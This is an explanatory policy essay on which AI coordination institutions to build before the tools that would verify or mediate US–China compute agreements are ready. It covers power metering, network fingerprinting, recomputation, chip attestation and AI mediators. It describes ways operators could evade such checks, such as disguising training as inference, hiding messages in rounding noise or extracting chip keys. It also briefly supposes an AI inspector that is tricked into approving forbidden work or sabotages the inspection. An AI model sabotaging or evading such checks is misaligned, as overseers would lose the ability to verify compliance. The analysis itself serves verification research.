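# Choosing which AI coordination institutions to build before the tools they need are ready

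## The decision and why it has to be made early

AI coordination institutions are the laws, technical standards, organisations and working relationships through which rival states or companies agree on rules for artificial intelligence and hold each other to them. Many of the proposed rules would depend on technology that does not yet work well enough, such as devices that show what a rival's chips are computing. The institutions take years to build, and nobody knows when the technology will be ready or whether leaders will want an agreement before then. Somebody therefore has to decide without this information which institutions to fund now and which to leave until later.

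### What the tools would do

Suppose the United States and China agreed that companies could use large data centres to run finished AI models, which is called inference, but not for pre-training, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, included a ban like this among the sample rules in its 2026 report on managing automated AI research. Neither government could reliably check today whether the other was complying. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training models or running them, and letting foreign inspectors read the code would reveal commercial and probably military secrets. Each government would also have to satisfy itself that the other had no large undeclared data centre. Neither could rely on a promise alone, because each would gain from training in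 secret while the other held back.

A verification tool is a technical means of checking whether a party keeps an agreed rule on AI. Here it might be a meter on the data centre's power supply. Pre-training tends to draw more power than inference, in large coordinated peaks, so an inspector could perhaps use the meter to tell the two apart without seeing any code. It is not yet known whether this would still work if the operator disguised one as the other. IFP considers no verification technique mature.

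A mediation tool is an AI system that helps parties find, draft or settle an agreement, or decides a dispute between them. Each government might tell the system, in confidence, the largest data centre it would exempt from the rule, and the system would look for a size limit both could accept. Later it might rule on whether an odd meter reading came from a breach or a broken cooling system. Mediation tools are the more speculative idea, partly because a government has obvious reasons to distrust a mediator built in the rival country.

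Governments could sign an agreement today without either tool, but IFP expects that they would then need large-scale inspections or would have to shut data centres down. This matters for "pacing", the current term for deliberately limiting the speed of automated AI research and development. If rivals can verify only that a data centre is shut down, they would have to pause this work instead of slowing it. A purely domestic rule is easier to enforce, because the threat of legal action may be enough, but it binds only one of the rivals.

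### Four things to build early

An agreement needs more than a working meter. Somebody needs the legal right to install the meter in a private building. The two sides have to mean the same thing by "pre-training". Somebody has to read the meter, and an official in Washington has to know whom to call in Beijing when the reading looks wrong. Governments and others can invest in meeting each of these needs before the meter exists.

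- A legal hook is a provision, adopted in advance, with which a government can quickly bring a rule, power or tool into force. A statute might let a minister order meters into large data centres once the technology has passed a named test.
- A data standard is an agreed definition or format for what the parties record and exchange: which chips count, how an operator lists them, what makes a workload pre-training.
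- A standing body is an organisation with staff, budget and mandate that exists before the agreement it may serve. The nearest American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office in the Department of Commerce that evaluates AI models.
- A trust relationship is working contact between rival parties' officials or experts that makes their later cooperation faster. The AI dialogue between the US and Chinese governments may grow into one.

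Pre-building means paying now for institutions that will be fully used only if a tool matures or a crisis comes. The staff may sit idle, the standard may describe chips that nobody uses any more, or the eventual agreement may concern something else.

### Lead time and date of need

Lead time is how long an institution takes to become operational after the decision to build it. The date of need is when leaders want an agreement and can use only what is already prepared. A narrow agreement between rivals, such as an "inference only" agreement, needs both the tool and the institution to be ready by that date, because neither is much use without the other.

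Let T be the number of years until the tool is ready and L the institution's lead time in years. If the builders wait for the tool before they start, the first checked agreement can come after T + L years. If they start today, it can come after T or L years, whichever is longer. Starting today therefore brings the agreement forward by T or L years, whichever is shorter.

Suppose, for illustration, that a meter needs three more years of work and an inspectorate takes two years to set up. Waiting for the meter before setting up the inspectorate would make an agreement possible in year five, while starting the inspectorate now would make one possible in year three. Starting now therefore helps only if leaders first want an agreement between those years. If they want one in year two, both approaches are too late. If they first want one in year eight, either approach is in time, but starting now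 means paying for an inspectorate that sits idle for six years.

The tool and the institution are not as separate as this suggests. IFP observes that no organisation currently has a mandate to make sure that verification technology is deployable if governments need it soon. A body with that mandate might shorten T. A cruder kind of agreement could also come before the tools. Intelligence agencies would probably do much of the checking, as they have in nuclear treaties, and shared definitions and a direct line to the other side would be useful even without new technology.

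Evidence on realistic lead times is thin. A remark in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *The Pacing of the Frontier* puts international treaties at possibly years, but it isn't a measurement. An American example is more concrete. In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act, an old statute that gives the president wide powers over industry, to obtain information from developers of advanced AI. It could use this power at once because the statute already existed. It took another eight months, until September, to propose a rule that would make the reporting permanent, and it never finalised that rule.

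The need for these institutions might arise when AI systems take over AI research, and IFP collects several forecasts of when that could happen. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has aimed for a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has a simple model in which AI does over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. Neither date is a forecast of when leaders will want a treaty, which could be earlier, after an accident, or never. But as of December 2026, OpenAI's date is about fifteen months away. If OpenAI meets it, an institution that takes two years to build will not be ready in time, even if work starts now.

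If nothing suitable is ready when leaders need to act, they will probably use whatever is available. Something like this happened in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the US administration restricting and selectively releasing advanced models with few rules or transparency. The AI company Anthropic suspended two of its models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals and are an odd way to manage the risks of a new model at home. IFP fears that public pressure could lead to worse measures, such as a general ban on new data centres, which would slow AI research and take away computing power that could be used to solve other problems.

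### Why the question is live

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict how much this would accelerate progress. The signatories see a real risk that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, so they argue that society may need the option to buy time. But they say every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole field together. Their one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

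The signatories are not asking anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to do not want a pause, and that the companies want to be able to slow down later with a third party's support. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Dean Ball, a signatory who works at OpenAI, describes a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. A tool that could only stop everything would be close to useless to such people, which is one reason they care about finer-grained verification.

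The number of signatories grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 (Willison, 2026) by 2 August. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines, a smaller laboratory. In a saved copy of the list, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 533 first-day names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI thus supplied about three quarters of the first-day names, so support was less evenly spread than press accounts of an industry-wide appeal suggest.

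The signatures are also from individuals, which is not the same as endorsement by their companies. Anthropic comes close to endorsement, since its chief executive and several other co-founders signed. OpenAI does too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Senior staff at Google and Meta signed, but their signatures don't commit the companies to anything.

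Four months later, on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again rejected a pause but called for slowing down and for legislation to pace the frontier. It also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports.

Losing six weeks matters to a company whose American competitors are rarely more than a few months away, but it is far less than some critics think necessary. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that bringing the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks international coordination is likely required, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible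 to negotiate it. In his view, the institutions are already needed. IFP does not think the present state of automation justifies limits, and wants only preparation. The two positions differ greatly on timing, but both favour having the institutions sooner than anyone is now on course to have them.

None of this settles what to build. The July statement's request is broad enough to cover an inspectorate, a chip registry, a statutory clause or a telephone line to Beijing, and the signatories did not rank these options.

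### Who decides, and what they can spend

Governments have the most money and the only legal authority, so they alone can adopt a legal hook or negotiate officially with a rival state. The sums under discussion are small for a government. IFP, which earlier proposed a staff of 184 for CAISI, wants Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year.

Private funders, chiefly philanthropic foundations, can act without waiting for Congress. They can pay for prizes, research teams, and hardware on which engineers build and attack prototypes. A single modern AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions, which a large foundation could afford. A funder could even set up a consortium for verification research without government involvement. IFP doubts that this would be enough, because competing companies may not work together closely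 without government leadership, and governments know best what an international agreement would have to check.

Companies hold the chips, the data centres and many of the engineers who understand them. A company that holds back alone for long will lose ground, but it can lend twenty engineers to design a meter without falling behind. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like the laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. Later, in September 2026, six companies voluntarily signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

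Advocacy groups have little money and no chips. Their main resource is political attention, both their own and that of the legislators who will listen to them. The July statement won some of that attention when Congressman Josh Gottheimer supported it in a *STATEMENT* of 4 August 2026. But other campaigns are competing for legislators' time. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists a letter defending openly available models, which Nvidia's chief executive promoted four days before the July statement, and an essay published the same day as the statement, in which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for spreading access to powerful AI widely. Senator Bernie Sanders has demanded an outright pause. A group that uses its one meeting with a senator's staff to explain a chip registry can't use that meeting to promote another proposal.

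Expert time may be the tightest constraint. IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. More people can eventually be trained with more money, but not this year. A new standing body that hired ten of the current specialists would take a fifth of the field away from building the tools the body is supposed to use.

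## How to judge when the tools will be ready

The calculation with T and L treated a tool's arrival as a single date, but researchers can truthfully announce that a tool works years before a government could rely on it to support an agreement. Anyone planning an inspectorate around the tool has to judge how much work remains, and most published evidence is about the early stages of that work.

### From a technical report to a range of dates

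It helps to split "ready" into four stages.

- Laboratory: the tool gives the right answer when nobody is trying to fool it.
- Hostile test: independent attackers with money, time and access to the hardware cannot fool it, or can do so only at a cost that makes cheating pointless.
- Real data centres: the tool runs on tens of thousands of chips, some of them old, without slowing the operator's business much or leaking its secrets.
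- Trust on both sides: experts from each rival have examined the tool and would advise their own leaders to rely on it.

A planner should first decide which rule the tool will check, because the same device can be ready for one rule and useless for another. For example, a camera on the loading dock shows whether chips have left the building, which is enough for a chip count but doesn't help check a ban on training. Next, the planner looks for the last stage that published evidence shows the tool has passed. A design paper or the announcement of a pilot isn't evidence that a tool has passed a stage. The planner then estimates the remaining work, and that estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions about money and staff.

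Last, the planner has to combine the estimates for the parts, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a method needs four components, each with a 70% chance of being ready by 2029. If the chances are independent, the method has a 24% chance of being ready by then. If there are instead three alternative methods, each with an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one is ready is 66%. In practice, the same few engineers work on most of these projects, so the projects will tend to succeed or fail together. This means 24% is too low and 66% is too high.

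### The published estimates

The most detailed estimates are two years old. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) listed dozens of mechanisms and guessed how long each would take to design and put in place. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The right-hand column below converts some of their estimates into dates, assuming a full effort starts in January 2027.

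| Tool | Years of work | Ready, if a full effort starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, whistleblower schemes, interviews | under 1 | during 2027 |
| Inspectors counting chips | under 1 | during 2027 |
| Comparing a site's power use with its declared chips | 1–2 | early 2028 to early 2029 |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | 1–2 | early 2028 to early 2029 |
| Protected areas on chips that run only approved code | 1–4 | early 2028 to early 2031 |
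| Re-running samples of declared work | 1–5 | early 2028 to early 2032 |
| Tamper-proof monitors attached to chips | 2–5 | early 2029 to early 2032 |
| A data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 | early 2028 to early 2033 |
| An AI system that evaluates the rival's models | 1–6 | early 2028 to early 2033 |

Scher and Thiergart's time estimates assume worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nothing like that has happened, so the time that has passed since November 2024 does not mean that the quicker tools are nearly finished. Scher and Thiergart also describe the estimates as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them.

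Their "medium" rating for technical difficulty, which most of the slower tools in the table received, means that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing innovation in a year. That is up to 200 person-years for a single tool. If IFP's optimistic count of barely 50 specialists is right, the entire field might need four years for one of these tools, working on nothing else. The pool of people who could help is larger than that count suggests. According to the organisers' page, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a one-day meeting on trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, though attending a workshop is a much smaller commitment than working on verification full time.

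*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares what states could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. The answer changes from "no" to "yes" for rules on what data centres compute, and from "no" to "maybe" for joint detection of emergencies. For AI-enabled weapons it improves only from "very limited" to "limited", because armies don't want inspectors to read the software in their drones.

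Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions. In their scenario, developers can train large models across many scattered small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and better algorithms quickly raise what a given number of chips can do. Armies and spy agencies also use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover. If some of these assumptions turn out false, a simpler scheme might be enough and might be ready sooner. But the five-year estimate also assumes a serious effort, which is optimistic because nobody has yet funded one. A planner who wants one number from this report could use "about five years after the money arrives" and treat it as a cautious estimate of the engineering time that does not account for politics.

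A third study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), focuses more on how the tools fit together than on dates. It draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features built into AI chips, separate devices that tap the network between chips, and separate sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people and consist of whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Each layer, fully built, could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a state that distrusts one can use another. According to the paper, the layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, but the technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research has advanced a good deal.

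### Tools that exist already

Satellites can photograph the construction of a data centre, and infrared images can show the steady heat from one in use. Intelligence agencies also use informants, intercepted messages and financial records. These methods are already in use and don't need the other side's permission. They work best on large sites. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and only about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts when they wrote. But a photograph is unlikely to show whether a building full of computers is doing AI work.

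Outside surveillance stops working for small computing clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 candidate mechanisms governments could use to check a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Scher cites an analysis of the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in which about half of the algorithmic innovations had required less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. In his view, secret data centres are the hardest problem, and automation will make it worse, because a covert project now needs rare human experts, who might talk, but will need only chips once AI systems can do the research.

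How ready outside surveillance is depends almost entirely on what the agreement bans. It is close to ready for a ban on giant training runs, but it may never be ready for a ban on research.

Inspections are technically ready. Inspectors visit declared sites, check each chip's identifier against a register, and leave cameras to detect anyone adding or removing chips. MIRI's *Summary* of the 2024 study notes that this could start almost immediately with current technology, and nuclear treaties provide precedents for it. The obstacle is getting permission to inspect. Another difficulty is that millions of AI chips were already in use by 2024, and no authority had kept a central record of them. These checks also don't show what a chip is being used for, so a chip at its declared site may still be doing forbidden work.

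### Metering power and traffic

Power meters are much better at helping inspectors find undeclared chips than at telling training from inference. An inspector can look for undeclared chips by comparing the electricity a site uses with what its declared chips ought to use, though this is harder where old and new chips, or AI and ordinary computers, share a building. Training can leave a visible pattern, as when training Llama 3.1 made power use across a data centre jump by tens of megawatts at a time. But Scher and Thiergart think an operator could hide such patterns at a fairly small sacrifice, for instance by accepting a slowdown of about 20% so that training looks like inference. A state that expects to gain a strategic advantage would readily accept that slowdown.

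As a remedy, Scher and Thiergart propose that an inspector look at the code while the operator runs its normal, permitted work, and record the power and network readings. After that, the inspector would need only the readings, and would ask to see code again if the readings drifted from the recorded pattern. They estimate that this would take under two years of work. It would make the meter far more useful, but the rival would have to let an inspector see some code at the start and again whenever the workload changed substantially.

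Limits on data links avoid this. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a small group of chips can answer users' questions almost on its own. Engineers could therefore arrange chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the cables and leave cameras, and nobody would have to read any code. This may be the best candidate for an early "inference only" agreement. However, the limits might rule out permitted services that use images or video, and they would fail if developers learned to train well over slow connections, as Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume they will.

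A more ambitious kind of network metering captures the traffic itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that would sit on every line between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes. They can later pick some and require the operator to supply the matching data inside a secure facility, where software checks whether the declared work produced that data.

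The inspectors can check a random sample of the operator's records instead of all of them. If a fraction p of the records is false and they check k, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With one record in a thousand falsified, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detection, however much traffic there was. The checking facility can therefore be much smaller than the data centre.

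Each side would normally fear that the other had tampered with the processor inside the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues' design removes the need for both sides to trust any single processor. It uses passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that copy the light signal, so the operator can see every bit that goes to the inspectors and recompute the hashes independently.

The gateway is still a specification and has not reached the laboratory stage. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Even after a demonstration, someone would have to guard the building against hidden transmitters, and messages could still be hidden in users' own inputs. The gateway makes it hard to get the results of a secret computation out, but it cannot stop the computation from running.

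### Re-running samples of work

This fingerprinting is useful only if the secure facility can repeat a computation and get the same answer. Until recently that looked doubtful. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and AI chips add in different orders depending on the software and the number of requests they handle together. Two runs of the same computation can therefore differ in their last digits even when nobody cheats. If inspectors must tolerate small differences, a cheat can hide messages in them or secretly run undeclared requests alongside the declared ones.

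Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. He ran several openly available models on rented Nvidia chips with unmodified software. When he fixed the chip model, the software versions, the number format, the way the work was split across chips and the number of simultaneous requests, the outputs matched to the last bit. Real randomness appeared only with a few routines that add results in whatever order they arrive, and these have become rare. An earlier method forced outputs to match by changing the software, which slowed the chips by about 20%. Cankaya's method only requires the operator to log its set-up and one extra number per step.

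Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces, bit for bit, the calculations of four kinds of Nvidia chip. Without such a program, an inspectorate might have to own every kind of chip it inspects. He tested it mostly on separate blocks of one small model, Qwen 3 4B, and checked one complete pass through all 36 layers.

It is a strong laboratory result, and it removes one of the main technical objections to recomputation. But the models were open, and no attacker was trying to exploit the method. A leading company would run much larger models with its own secret software, and the checking facility would need the exact details of both. Recomputation would therefore still depend on the trusted data centre, for which the estimate is one to six years. Re-running a training run is a further problem that these experiments did not address.

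### Chips, proofs and AI inspectors

Some of the tools that look best on paper are the furthest from use. One is chip attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a report about itself, such as where it is or which program it is running. Nvidia's H100 already has features like this that protect customers from ordinary hackers, but nobody has shown that they would protect a treaty from a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. A government that extracted the key could make a false report look genuine. Rival governments also won't readily trust hardware from each other's suppliers. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single method of detecting tampering in design and manufacture is sufficient against a highly capable adversary.

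If existing chips prove too weak, manufacturers will have to build new ones, and Scher and Thiergart expect it would take more than a year for new chips to make up most of the computing power in use. The alternative is to seal an existing chip in a tamper-proof box with a small, simpler processor that monitors it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version of this could be designed and tested in under two years. Those two years have passed, and IFP still considers no technique mature. The necessary effort was probably never made, though the original estimate may have been somewhat optimistic.

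Cryptographic proofs would avoid most of the arguments about hardware. An operator can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an inspector that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the model. The mathematics is sound, and researchers have made the proofs much faster. But *HadAgent* (2026), a paper on decentralised AI services, still describes them as needing too much computation to be practical for large models. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI design, relies first on network taps and isolated checking rooms, and treats proofs as a fallback to adopt "if and when they mature". That order also seems right for planning an institution.

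An AI inspector would read a company's code, experiment logs and documents inside a secure environment, and report only whether it found a violation. A human inspector can't easily do this, because a human would remember the company's trade secrets. Companies already sell AI systems that review code for bugs, and Scher considers automated review one of the best methods for monitoring declared organisations. But he notes that inspectors have to be sure that the review happens every time, that nobody has tricked the AI into approving forbidden work, and that the AI is not sabotaging the inspection. Ordinary code review provides little evidence about whether these conditions can be met, so AI inspectors have passed the laboratory stage for finding bugs but not yet for finding treaty violations.

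### The first pilots

Two small companies are trying to move parts of this work from the laboratory to the later stages. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes both efforts but contains no results from either. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed where outsiders attack verification mechanisms on working H100 servers.

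Amodo seems to be making slow progress. *Fides*, an open-source project that imitates such a tap in software, reports that Amodo graded the 17 engineering tasks its approach requires and found 4 active, 6 not started, 7 not on track and 1 uncertain. These second-hand figures add up to 18, so at least one is wrong, but however they are corrected, most of the tasks were late or not started. The uncertain task is wiping memory, which would prove that a rack holds no hidden model or data. One commentator interprets an early Amodo test as showing that the wipe took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

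Lucid Computing's testbed deserves close attention because it targets the stage with the least evidence. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first version that uses two servers with eight chips each and tests three claims, one of them about where the computation runs. The host institute controls the attacks, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. Both sides agree on the publication rules before testing starts, so failures will be published as well as successes.

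Sixteen chips are far fewer than the 100,000 or more that Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for. Success at this scale would still justify moving recomputation or attestation up a stage for the claim tested. Failure would also be useful, particularly if it showed that an attack works against the principle rather than against one badly made device.

No pilot has yet reached the fourth stage, and it is hard to see how one could without Chinese engineers. The mostly Western researchers who met in Berkeley to plan verification work thought that mainland China had essentially no community working on treaty verification. Beijing may still see a device as American even after American experts have spent two years trying to break it. None of the estimates in the table allows much time to involve Chinese engineers, because they assume that the political will already exists.

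### Mediation tools

Proposals for mediation tools fall roughly into three kinds. A facilitator interviews each party separately, drafts a common position, and revises the draft after collecting objections. In automated negotiation, each party has an AI delegate, and the delegates look for a deal through a neutral system before reporting back. An arbitrator takes evidence from both sides over private channels and decides the dispute, and either party can appeal to a human.

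The best-known experiment concerns facilitation. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of a system called the Habermas Machine, with more than 5,000 participants in Britain. Members of small groups wrote down their views on a contested public question. The system drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, then revised it after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This advantage is modest but real, and language models have improved a great deal since.

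It shows rather little about talks between states, because the participants, unlike government negotiators, had no secrets, spoke only for themselves and had no particular reason to lie. Of these complications, lying is the hardest to prevent by design. In the earlier example, each government privately tells the mediator the largest data centre it would exempt, and each will be tempted to misstate that limit to pull the compromise its way.

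The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem in economics applies when a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both. No set of rules can then guarantee every worthwhile trade if both parties take part voluntarily, pursue their own interest and receive no outside subsidy. In the textbook case, each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a trade would be worthwhile half the time. Under the best possible rules, trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, which is 28% of the time, and the parties lose about 16% of the total possible gain.

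A cleverer AI mediator does not solve this problem, because it comes from the parties' incentives. The problem can be less severe when rivals negotiate repeatedly, because they have reputations to protect, and when they negotiate over more issues, because more deals are possible. Real negotiators also don't calculate the optimal lie. We can only guess how much any of this would help in a negotiation over AI.

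AI arbitration is further along in commerce. Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing its awards. But two nuclear powers arguing about an odd meter reading lack the contract and the court enforcement that those commercial parties have. They would probably accept an AI system's opinion on a technical fact long before they accepted its verdict on who had cheated.

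A planner can therefore divide mediation tools by how much the parties must trust them. Each delegation can already use its own model to draft text and compare proposals, and its own staff can check the output. This requires no new institution, but if both sides use products built on the same underlying model, they may share its blind spots. A mediator that holds both sides' secrets must run on hardware that neither government can spy on. That requires the trusted data centre, so the mediator's range of dates can't start earlier than the data centre's. Binding AI arbitration between rival states is too far off to estimate a date for.

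### Setting the tools against the date of need

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research are the best available guide to when the institutions will be needed, though a rough one. IFP reports that leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI have estimated full automation by 2028, while the date in METR's simple model is 2032. Measurements of software engineering give some support to the earlier date, because the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a person would take, has been doubling about every seven months. Research also requires judging which experiments are worth running, and the evidence is less clear on whether models can do that.

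Some evidence points to slower progress. IFP notes that Epoch AI, which runs independent tests of AI systems, had seen no recent acceleration in capabilities as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own tests suggested that its newest models had moved onto a faster trend. Full automation might also only keep progress at its present rate. And leaders may want an agreement well before or well after that automation arrives.

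A crude calculation shows how much the start date matters. It assumes that leaders will want an agreement at some point between January 2027 and January 2032, with every moment equally likely. It also assumes that a full effort on the tools starts in January 2027 and that each tool is equally likely to arrive at any point in its estimated range. Limits on data links, which would take one to two years, would then have a 70% chance of being ready in time. A trusted data centre, which would take one to six years, would have a 32% chance. If the effort starts two years later, the chances fall to 30% and 8%.

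These percentages are rough, because they leave out the chance that leaders never want an agreement and treat the two dates as unrelated. But the comparison is fairly robust. Coarse tools have a good chance of being ready in time if work starts now, finer ones are more likely than not to be late, and delay makes both much less likely to be ready. If leaders want an agreement before the end of 2027, they will have very little beyond inspectors, cameras, satellites and whistleblowers.

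### Whether AI will speed up the tools or the need for them

The two dates are linked because the AI systems that automate AI research could also do verification research, which would make the tools ready sooner. IFP describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, over a similar period of five to seven days. Verification research has about 50 people working on it, so it has more to gain from such help than almost any other field.

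AI will speed up some parts of the work more than others, though. Suppose a tool needs four years of work, half of it software. If AI makes the software half four times faster, the project takes two and a half years. Even if AI makes programming instantaneous, the project still takes two years, because the other half is making devices, installing them in guarded buildings and persuading a suspicious rival that they are safe. Even a simple sensor might take "many months or a couple years" to produce in the millions, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate.

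AI research also has physical limits because experiments need chips, though Scher notes that researchers disagree about how tight this limit is. But it has no equivalent of the fourth stage, since a laboratory can automate its research without Beijing's consent. Faster AI will therefore probably bring forward the date when the tools are needed by more than it brings forward the completion of any tool that depends on new hardware or joint approval. Recomputation software and AI code review are the most likely exceptions, because most of the remaining work on them is programming and testing.

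Attackers will get the same help from AI. A system that helps developers find flaws in a tap's software before the tap goes into service can also help attackers find them afterwards, so a tool that passes a hostile test in 2027 may have to pass a harder one in 2028. The second stage is therefore never quite finished. Planners should include time for repeat tests in any range of dates, and an institution that depends on one tool needs a way to keep working after somebody breaks it.

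## How to value an institution built before its tool

Whether a government should set up the inspectorate now depends partly on the range of dates when the tool might be ready. It also depends on how much would be lost in a year of delay, how much idle inspectors would cost, and how likely the government is to build the wrong thing. Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s, mostly about land and factories. The assumptions behind their best-known result, which seems to favour waiting, only partly hold here.

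### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land that could not be restored afterwards. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Suppose development is equally likely to bring later generations a gain of 10 or a loss of 8, and leaving the land alone brings 0. The average is a gain of 1, so an analyst who works with averages would develop now. Someone who waits to learn which outcome to expect would develop only in the good case, for an average gain of 5. Waiting is worth 4 more, so developing now makes sense only if the income from the extra years exceeds 4.

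That difference of 4 is the option value, the worth of being able to act later, once more is known, without being obliged to. If a and b are the later payoffs from the two choices, the option value is

E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b])

where E is the average over everything that might happen. The first term is what a person can expect who learns the payoffs before choosing, and the second is for a person who has to choose on averages. The difference is never negative. It is zero if nobody learns anything in the meantime, or if no news could change the choice.

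Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the same formula fits a model from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on business investment. In that model, a firm decides whether to sink money into a widget factory before it knows the future price of widgets. Environmental economists had called what the formula calculates a value of information, while investment economists had called it the value of being able to postpone. Fisher pointed out that the firm gains only if it both postpones building and learns something in the meantime.

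The effect can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, begin with a canal through Everglades National Park. A government that holds off this year can still dig the canal next year, but a government that digs it cannot restore the park, so the benefits should exceed the costs by some margin before it starts. In their model the value V of a project drifts up and down at random while its cost F stays fixed. The best policy is to invest when V first reaches

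V* = F × b / (b − 1)

where b is the solution greater than 1 of ½σ²b(b − 1) + αb = r. Here σ² is the yearly variance of V's growth, α its average growth rate and r the interest rate. With no average growth, an interest rate of 2% and a variance of 0.02 (swings of about 14% a year), b is 2. The investor should then wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

McDonald and Siegel note that waiting would have no value if the investor could always get the cost back. An inspectorate differs from a canal because a government can get some of the cost back by reassigning the inspectors and subletting their offices. It cannot recover the months it spent on recruitment and security clearances, or the political effort behind the founding statute. The extra margin applies only to what the government cannot recover, so the case for setting up an inspectorate before its meter exists doesn't have to be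 as strong as the rule, taken at face value, would require.

In the basic model, the investor can also wait forever. McDonald and Siegel add a constant chance that the project suddenly becomes worthless, which has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In the example above, a 4% yearly chance lowers the threshold from 2 times the cost to 1.5 times, and a 20% chance lowers it to about 1.2 times. A rival's willingness to sign an AI agreement could easily be that fragile.

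### What building early is worth

McDonald and Siegel's investor gets the project as soon as they pay for it. If a government needs two years to set up an inspectorate, building early also creates an option, because the government can then act quickly once the tool arrives. Waiting preserves the option to choose which institution to build.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes the same conflict for pollution. A coal-burning utility can't recover the money it spends on scrubbers, which is a reason to wait for better information about the damage, but greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to act sooner. In AI, the counterpart of the gases is whatever happens while there is no verified agreement. For example, a company might train a dangerous system in that period, and setting up the inspectorate afterwards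 would not reverse the training.

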